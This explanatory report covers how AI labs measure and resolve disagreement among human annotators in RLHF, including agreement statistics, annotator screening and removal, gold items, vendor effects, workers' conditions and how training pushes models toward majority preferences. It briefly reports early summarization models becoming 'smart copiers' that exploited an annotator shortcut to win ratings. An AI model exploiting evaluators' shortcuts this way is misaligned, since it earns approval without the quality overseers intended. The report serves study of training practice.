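# How AI labs resolve disagreement among human annotators

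## What annotators do and how their disagreement is measured

AI labs, the companies that build AI models, pay people to judge their models' output and then train the models on those judgments. These people are called annotators, though companies also call them labelers, raters, contributors or attempters. An annotator might compare two answers to the same question, score a single answer from 1 to 7, flag an invented fact, or write the answer the model should have given. Some annotators work directly for a lab, and many come through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage them.

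In the figures that labs have published, two annotators who read the same pair of answers under the same instructions typically choose different winners about a quarter of the time. Labs still need something definite to train on, so they settle or avoid these disagreements by screening annotators, counting votes, letting reviewers overrule annotators, dropping items that split opinion, and rewriting the instructions. They mostly treat these steps as quality control, but the steps also affect whose idea of a good answer the model learns.

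### How a judgment reaches the model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described it in full for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two responses and a label for the better one. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, the model trained on the contractors' answers responded to prompts from a set of about 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored the responses,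 and an algorithm adjusted the first model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model turns labels into scores by treating each label as the outcome of a slightly random choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, it puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that an annotator will prefer the higher-scored one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1.1 means 75%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. For each label, training imposes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If three in four annotators favor A on a certain kind of pair, the average penalty is lowest when A scores about 1.1 higher. Training therefore still works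 when labels conflict, but the gap between the scores shrinks. A small gap can result either from annotators all finding the two answers nearly equal or from two groups holding strong opposing preferences, and the scores do not distinguish these cases.

Most of an annotator's assessment of a response never reaches the reward model. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, annotators rated the trustworthiness of references, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared two answers on several counts before giving an overall verdict. Annotators did not have to complete every part each time, but a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. Only the overall verdict was used in training, with "much better" and "better" merged into one label.

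Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of the annotators. To test how well it does this, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have.

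A model trained on annotators' preferences will also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI version of this method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarize text. The models became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model learned a shortcut that annotators shared, and the researchers could not have detected the problem from a high agreement rate.

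By 2026, human labels are one of several inputs. AI models also grade responses (AI feedback), and some tasks can be checked automatically. For example, a model that writes code can run it and learn from whether it works. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature on data workers published by 凤凰网, points out that no such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. Labs have responded by paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for scoring a response. The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who joined a project of several hundred people at the vendor Mercor. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and explained in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Katya's next assignment was closer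 to the older kind of work. She rated chatbot conversations with real users on qualities such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

The labs' limited public statements fit this picture. OpenAI reports working with experienced professionals to create data that represents real knowledge work (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three uses for crowd workers: choosing between responses, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior. Annotators therefore still compare responses, alongside a newer kind of work in which people can also disagree about what belongs in the rubric.

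### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. (An item is one unit to be judged, for example a prompt with two responses.) Its weakness is that people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If two annotators each choose the first response half the time, by chance they would both pick the first in 25% of cases and both pick the second in another 25%, so they would agree 50% of the time. If they actually agree on 73% of items, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, which puts their agreement a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

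The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators mark responses as safe or unsafe, and each marks 90% of them safe. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed rate of 85% is higher than the 73% above, but kappa is only about 0.17.

A lab cannot tell from either number how disagreement is spread across items. An agreement rate of 73% could come from a dataset in which everyone agrees on 46% of the items and picks at random on the rest, or from one in which every item splits annotators 84 to 16. In the first dataset, a lab might do well to find the items that annotators label at random and leave them out. The second has no such items, and a few more votes on each item would usually reveal the majority view. A lab needs several labels per item to tell the two datasets apart.

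Agreement is also different from being right. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, researchers had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. They measured agreement with alpha, which can be read much like kappa. o3, an OpenAI model that served as an automated judge, agreed with the human average more closely (0.58) than each person did with the average of the others (0.32). When the researchers examined cases where o3 and the people differed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggested that crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is some evidence of human error, though the researchers had also designed the test that o3 was applying.

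### The rates labs have published

The best-known figures date from 2019 to 2022 and describe models that are long out of use, but they remain useful because the papers explain who was compared with whom. The table below covers the three OpenAI projects above and two more papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to the summarization task with closer supervision of annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported on Anthropic's early chat assistant. The table's last column applies the kappa formula to each published rate, assuming that annotators spread their choices evenly over the options.

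| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (four options) | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (four options) | Researchers with annotators, positive-sentiment task | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (four options) | Researchers with annotators, summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 0.54 |
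| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 74% | 0.48 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced none | 77.3% | 0.55 |
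| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with annotators | about 63% | 0.26 |

The 2019 figures look worse than they are because annotators chose among four options, so guessing would have matched only 25% of the time. Adjusted for chance, the researchers' 60% agreement is about as good as 73% on a two-way choice. There was still a real gap between researchers and annotators. Stiennon and colleagues blamed the earlier setup for a mismatch between the quality researchers wanted and the quality annotators judged. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback, and trained annotators specifically to agree with them. On summaries, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from roughly 0.28 to 0.54.

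The researchers disagreed among themselves about as often as the annotators did, even though they had designed the task and knew what they wanted from it. They agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, give or take four points, against 72% for annotators. Careless contractors are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues had already written that their questions lacked an "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs were similar.

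Annotators agree much less often when the two samples they compare are similar, so a lab can raise its agreement rate by sending out easier pairs. In the 2020 summarization work, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a sample from a weaker model and a summary written by a person. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons with each other. This may mean that most of their disagreements were oversights, or that colleagues tend to give way to one another in discussion.

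Small differences in agreement between papers mean little, partly because papers count ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Nakano and colleagues kept them and counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement, so the kappas for their project are probably a little too high.

Anthropic itself called its 63% agreement rate poor next to OpenAI's results, and policy is probably part of the reason. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers apply their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that a large and varied dataset would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked one, and it did not select workers by agreement. The task was also looser, since workers chatted with the model about anything they liked. A high rate of agreement with researchers also partly reflects how thoroughly the researchers have taught annotators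 to judge as they do. Somewhat surprisingly, the InstructGPT figures show that annotators who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had passed it.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is plain error. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Some comes from the guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators how to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of weight but warned that no firm rules existed for trading one off against another, so two careful readers could follow them and still disagree. Prompts can also be ambiguous. The InstructGPT annotators had not written the users' prompts and had to guess what the users meant. Annotators may have different tastes,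 with one preferring a short summary and another a full one. They also differ in values, for instance over whether a model should help with a request that could do harm. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, then asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the "correct" label for the same response could depend on the stage of the project. An agreement rate does not distinguish these causes, though they call for different remedies. Extra votes help with random slips and clearer guidelines help with confusion, but neither can show which side is right when annotators understand the question and want different things from the model.

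### What the sources can show

Research papers from the labs give the fullest account of procedure, often including the wording of the instructions. But they are the labs' own descriptions of particular research projects, and a company may handle its commercial models differently. The labs disclose very little about current models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, runs to more than 200 pages but has only two sentences in its section on crowd workers. One describes what the workers do, and the other covers pay and working conditions. The section gives no headcount, agreement rate or rule for adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by a further decision. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has the same two sentences almost word for word. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has two sentences on data that the company and its vendors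 create, though it follows an EU form that covers where data came from and not how people labeled it. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists training data and methods as undisclosed.

Published datasets and their dataset cards let outsiders check the labels. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) is an outside audit of preference data that Anthropic released. But a dataset contains only what the lab chose to release, and if only one person labeled each pair, outsiders can't use it to measure how often annotators disagree.

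Vendor documentation covers a stage that the lab may never see. When Ziegler and colleagues used Scale AI, they sent its system a text with four possible continuations and got back the number of the chosen one. Any checking Scale did happened before it returned that number. A manual can show what reviewers are able to change, but not how often they do so or how they behave when a deadline is close.

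The best evidence on annotators' working conditions comes from workers, since labs are unlikely to publicize problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, has sections on unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. The workers who chose to speak, often under false names for fear of reprisal, may not be typical. Their accounts are also hard to connect to any particular model. For example, the managers of one Mercor worker, Katya, referred to the company whose AI they were training only as "the client".

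## How annotators are chosen, tested and removed

Companies remove much of the disagreement before anyone labels an item for training. They hire people whose judgments on test items closely match those of the company's own staff, keep testing them on the job, and stop giving work to those whose scores fall too low. This is sensible because some annotators are careless and some cheat. But it also narrows the range of opinion among the people who stay, and published agreement rates usually cover only them.

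Removing annotators who disagree with the majority can greatly increase measured agreement. If 80 out of 100 annotators think a chatbot may tell a certain kind of joke and 20 think it may not, two annotators picked at random will agree about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the company drops the 20, agreement rises to 100%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Screening at OpenAI and Anthropic

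For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. They chose their contractors with a four-part test:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text. The researchers had labeled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
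- Candidates ranked several model responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each response from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to build a team that covered a broad range of areas between them.

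The cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third. They were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized results.

For rankings, 75% is a demanding standard. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarization project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test, though the tasks were different and the test may have used clearer cases. Luck also affects who passes. On a test with 50 comparisons, a candidate who agrees with the researchers 73% of the time in the long run would reach the cutoff a little more than a third of the time, and one who agrees 80% of the time would miss it about one time in five.

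It is unclear what the screening achieved. OpenAI hired a second group through the same vendors without screening them, to check its results with people who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened annotators did. The unscreened annotators also agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, even though the screening had favored people who agreed with the researchers. This doesn't prove that the test was useless, because InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that almost any group would probably have noticed. If screening made a difference, it was more likely on sensitive prompts, which the overall figures don't show separately.

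Anthropic took a different approach in the same year and did not filter annotators by agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project that drew about 80% of its data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers invited US-based workers with "master" status, which Amazon awards for a strong record on the platform. They had also tried the general and international pools, where spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, though they did not study this systematically. They then identified the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and read their conversations with the model. Those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied stayed on for the rest of the project. The researchers also banned a small number of people for very poor work.

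Anthropic reasoned that people who write well and draw a model into interesting conversations probably also judge its answers better, though *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this link as a conjecture. Writing was also easier to check than labels. Anthropic was still selecting people, and a preference for fluent, inventive writers may also narrow the pool.

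One result gives some support to the lighter approach. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. This is probably because a reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so individual errors partly cancel out. Random errors make training less efficient, but they do not push the model toward any particular view. However, the sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was unrepresentative. Neither company tested the lighter approach directly by training one model on labels from screened annotators and another on labels from unscreened ones.

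### The vendor's influence

When a lab hires through a vendor, the vendor's training and habits can also affect the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 preference pairs that the chipmaker NVIDIA released. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, managed those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators fluency in the language.

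All of them used the same scale. They could call either response slightly better (1 point), better (2) or much better (3), with a minus sign when the first response won. NVIDIA then combined several annotators' scores for each pair. Scale AI's annotators gave noticeably stronger verdicts:

| Part of the dataset | Vendor | Source of prompts | Where combined scores cluster | Standard deviation of scores |
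|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and +2 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and +2 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 | 1.70 |

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to take a clear side, while Translated's annotators more often hedge. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, and two models are less likely to differ much on a simple request. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker. Scores also clustered near zero in HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier NVIDIA dataset that drew on ShareGPT.

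The second explanation, the source of the prompts, can't fully account for the difference, because the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT and annotators still expressed strong preferences on them. Coding questions may produce clearer winners, though, since a program often either works or fails. Annotators in different countries may also use rating scales differently. NVIDIA would need to give both vendors the same items to separate these causes. Until someone does that, a lab that trains on the strength of preferences should be wary of comparing strengths across vendors.

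Wang and colleagues credit the dataset's high agreement partly to strict recruitment and the removal of "under-performing annotators". They also filtered the labels.

### Gold items and running scores

Testing continues after hiring, often with gold items, whose answers the company has fixed in advance. The company mixes them in with ordinary items so that annotators can't tell which ones count. In a simple version, an annotator's score is the share of their last 20 gold items that they got right, so each miss costs five points. A company can also score annotators by how often they match colleagues who labeled the same items. That saves it from writing an answer key, but it lowers the score of anyone who regularly ends up in the minority. (Some systems use a statistical model to give low scorers' labels less weight instead of removing the people.)

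Companies publish little about how they run these tests, and much of the detail comes from workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. A worker at the vendor Telus reported that the company rates its workers every week using quality-control tasks. The training covered only ordinary cases, but several times a week this worker received tasks it hadn't prepared them for. A worker at GlobalLogic, another vendor, had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, relying on documents that did not cover the range of AI responses they saw each day.

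An annotator who matches the official answer 95% of the time in the long run would meet a 97% target on only about a quarter of 100-question tests. If the task were comparisons like those in OpenAI's early projects, where careful people agreed about 73% of the time, an annotator could reach 97% only by learning to predict the answer key. The target is more reasonable for tasks such as checking a date or a calculation.

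Annotators' scores also depend on how the company words the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a project in which crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers, which the project calls the "approval rate", also rose. The term suggests how easily agreement with researchers becomes a grade for the worker. If asked only for an overall preference, the annotators would have scored lower without being any less careful.

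Gold items measure different things depending on their subject. An annotator who prefers a response that gives the wrong boiling point for water was probably inattentive or didn't know the right one. But when the responses differ over whether to help a user write a cruel joke about an ex-partner, a "wrong" answer may only mean that the annotator has different standards from whoever wrote the answer key.

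Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority, as representatives of the population, to decide how the system should behave. Testing annotators against the designers' answers makes sense in the first role, where designers can overrule annotators they disagree with. Agreement between annotators is informative in that role and when they are judging facts. But if a company wants to learn what a population thinks, or to let its representatives decide, Coyne argues that it should not necessarily expect much agreement. Removing people for disagreeing would then bias the sample.

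### Warnings, suspensions and unpaid work

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss particular targets, and may suspend those workers until they pass another test. Of the workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

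A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, was suspended for violating community guidelines and got what looked like a template reply from support. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the suspension lifted, and the worker concluded that it had been based only on an automated flag. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, lost marks when someone without that expertise reviewed their answer. Managers often discouraged appeals because they took too much work, and told workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks. This worker complained that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". If annotators can recover from a disputed mark only by earning good ones, it is safer for them to guess what reviewers want than to defend an unusual answer.

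Annotators are judged on speed as well as quality. Among the 69% of respondents whose jobs set an expected time per task, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limit. An annotator who stops to think about a difficult item can therefore lose standing even if their answer is good.

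Testing also leads to unpaid work. In the same survey, 53% said they weren't paid for qualification tests. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired, and the worker earned nothing for it. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform where mathematicians write problems to challenge a model, at an advertised $50 an hour. Other mathematicians must approve each problem, and if the model solves it quickly, the platform counts it as "too easy" and doesn't pay for the time. About half the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, at $25 an hour.

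On Mechanical Turk, one requester's decision can affect a worker's access to other requesters' tasks. A requester can reject finished work and refuse to pay for it. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, and many requesters admit only workers whose rate is above a threshold. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a case in which mass rejections sharply lowered workers' ratings and in effect blacklisted them through no fault of their own. When the workers asked Amazon to step in, it replied that it could not "get involved in disputes between workers and requesters."

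Such a drop is hard to reverse. A worker with 990 approvals out of 1,000 tasks has an approval rate of 99%. One batch of 100 rejections brings it down to 90%. To get back to 95%, the worker needs 1,100 more approvals with no rejections, all from requesters who accept workers with rates below 95%.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that workers still often don't know why they have lost access. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people who had done AI training for Uber, which now supplies such workers to other companies. One of them, who had already trained AI for Google through another firm, lost the Uber contract after about a week, in an email that gave no reason. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads excerpted, and wrote that decent pay depended partly on satisfying each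 platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on 137 interviews with data workers in Europe and describes their dependence on algorithms that assign tasks and sometimes set pay.

Some annotators are dismissed for reasons other than their scores. Fowler, a screenwriter whose first-person account Longreads (2026) excerpted, was hired and fired, always abruptly, on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change, which suggests that some of these dismissals were unrelated to performance. But workers who get no explanation can't tell whether the project was canceled or they failed a test, and some will probably respond by giving whatever answers seem safest.

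### Telling dissent from carelessness

There are good reasons to remove some annotators, even when a lab wants diverse opinions. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that vendors working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. A person who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they tried to sabotage training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one.

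Agreement scores will catch some bad annotators. On two-way choices, an annotator who guesses will match a balanced answer key about half the time, and one who always picks the worse response will do much worse. Someone who uses AI is harder to catch. In *HumanAgencyBench*, o3 agreed with the average human rating more than individual people did, so an annotator who pasted every item into a chatbot might get a better agreement score than honest colleagues.

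OpenAI's contractors use other methods, at least according to the project document that Cox obtained. It tells reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs of AI use it lists include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. Reviewers must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, since that would help cheaters hide. This is reasonable, but an honest person who works fast can't easily rebut an accusation without knowing its basis. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, had the same complaint about unexplained suspensions, which platforms justify as a defense against scammers.

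An annotator who consistently holds a minority view can get the same score as a careless one. Suppose two annotators are choosing the better response in each pair. The first pays attention half the time and guesses otherwise. The second reads everything and matches the answer key except on requests that are legal but risky, which make up a quarter of the items. Both would score about 75%. A company that looks only at the score would treat them alike, even though it could do without the first and might learn something from the second's disagreements.

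More data would separate them. If the company shows both annotators the same items again some weeks later, with the two responses in reverse order, the first will repeat their choice only about 63% of the time, assuming that their attention lapses at random, while the second will nearly always repeat it. The first annotator's misses will be spread across all subjects, while the second's will fall within one. Other annotators who share the second's view will disagree with the key on the same items, whereas another guesser would share only a quarter of the first annotator's misses. Written reasons also help. NVIDIA required a justification of one or two sentences for every preference, from which a reviewer can often tell whether the annotator noticed the issue that mattered, provided that a chatbot didn't write it.

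An annotator can pass the repeat test and still judge badly, for example by always picking the longer response or by holding a firm but mistaken belief about a fact. A company can check factual items against a reliable source, but no such source exists for questions of value. Stable, reasoned disagreement on those questions is weak grounds for removing an annotator, unless the company only wants annotators to reproduce its own view.

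To run these checks, a company has to record who gave each label and keep the labels of annotators it later removes. Otherwise, nobody can tell how many of them were careless and how many simply disagreed. Comparing dissenters with one another also requires several people to label the same item, which many projects avoid because of the cost.

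## When only one person labels each item

Many projects have only one person label each item, so no item in their datasets has conflicting labels. The annotators still disagree with one another, though, and training has to combine their labels. With common settings, the finished chatbot follows the majority far more closely than the size of the majority would suggest.

### How common single labeling is

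Ouyang and colleagues wrote that most of the comparisons OpenAI collected for InstructGPT were labeled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons". They acknowledged that repeat labels could have helped identify subjects on which contractors disagreed, where a single model was unlikely to suit all of them. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases. If a text mostly affects a minority group, for example, a lab may want to give more weight to annotators from that group, but it has to find the disagreement first.

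*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA used one annotator per response for its first HelpSteer dataset and at least three for the successor, HelpSteer2.

A lab can also spot-check agreement by giving a small share of the items to several people, which is cheaper than doing so for every item. In a project on models that criticize their own answers, OpenAI generally gave 5% of ranking tasks to ten labelers to check the labelers' quality (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). If 50 tasks out of 1,000 go to ten people and the rest to one, the project needs 1,450 labels, compared with 3,000 if three people do every task. Ten labels are enough to tell a 9-to-1 split from an even one. But nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed on the other 950 tasks.

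Skipping an extra label saves little money when the task is a simple comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, puts the cost of one human-annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs for that project, and software curated tens of millions more. At those rates, two extra labels on each of 500,000 pairs would cost $100,000 to $700,000. Extra labels would cost far more if they came from professionals who spend hours on each task.

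There is also a statistical case for single labels. A lab collecting 50,000 labels can ask ten people about each of 5,000 prompts or one person about each of 50,000. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used both designs to train AI graders to predict how opinion would split, though the labels came from an AI model instead of people. In theory, single labels are enough because different annotators label similar prompts, so a grader can learn from the whole collection what share of people would choose each label, while the lab covers ten times as many prompts.

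It is hard to say how common single labeling is in 2026. Wang, Dong and colleagues complained that Meta had disclosed little more than the amount of data for its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data.

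Indirect evidence suggests that many researchers still regard single labeling as normal. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison, and kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required data on how annotators had split, so it dropped most of one dataset because those comparisons had only one label each. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep each person's label. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, however, several annotators labeled each pair.

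Chatbot users also supply single labels. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. Users know what they meant by the question, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a company can't add gold items or require repeat labels, since users decide what to ask.

### How training combines the labels

Suppose many prompts ask for feedback on a poem, and each comes with a blunt response, A, and a gentle one, B. Each pair goes to one annotator, picked at random from a population in which a share p prefers blunt feedback. No pair has conflicting labels, but a share p of all labels favors A. The reward model's input doesn't include who gave each label, so training has the same effect as if one inconsistent person had labeled everything.

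Call the gap between the two scores d, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) be the probability that the reward model derives from it. Averaged over all labels, the training penalty (the logistic loss) is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. While the predicted probability is below p, widening the gap lowers the penalty, and once it is above p, widening the gap raises it. The minimum is therefore where σ(d) = p, which gives

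d = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Training has preserved the split up to this point, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 60% from it.

The next stage exaggerates it. When the lab trains the chatbot on these scores, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved. At the optimum, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). The odds of A against B are then

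(starting odds) × e^(d/β) = (starting odds) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives blunt feedback about 98% of the time. If β is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and the chatbot keeps the 60/40 split. The table shows how often the chatbot would choose A for other majorities, with the same even starting point.

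| Annotators who prefer A | Gap in scores | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that without any penalty, even a 51% majority's preference would prevail every time. A lab can therefore end up close to majority rule without ever counting votes.

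Training a chatbot to almost always give the response most annotators prefer is useful when the minority labels are mistakes. If 40% of annotators prefer response B because they missed a factual error in it, a chatbot that gives B 40% of the time would be much worse than one that almost never does. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's early preference data, where much of the disagreement may be random. They also tested a training method with separate controls for variety and for closeness to the starting model. Quality fell as they moved toward giving each response as often as annotators preferred it, and they suggest that noise in the labels was one reason.

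When the minority has different tastes, the same arithmetic removes variety that nobody objected to. If 55% of annotators favor one of two synonyms, the chatbot will use it 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization, which has the same optimum but doesn't use a separate reward model. When they asked it for 100 short stories about a doctor and a family member, it frequently reused the same name for the doctor.

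The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The lab has plenty of labels and assigns annotators to items at random. If one contractor labels all the poems, that contractor's taste takes the place of the population's.
- The reward model can fit the true share for each kind of pair.
- A and B are the only possible responses. A real chatbot might find a third that satisfies both groups.
- Training reaches the optimum. Labs often stop earlier, which weakens the effect, and OpenAI's final InstructGPT models also had an extra training term that the formula leaves out.
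- The starting model has no preference. If it gives B ten times as often as A, a 60% majority for A leads to A about 85% of the time at β = 0.1, and only 13% of the time at β = 1.

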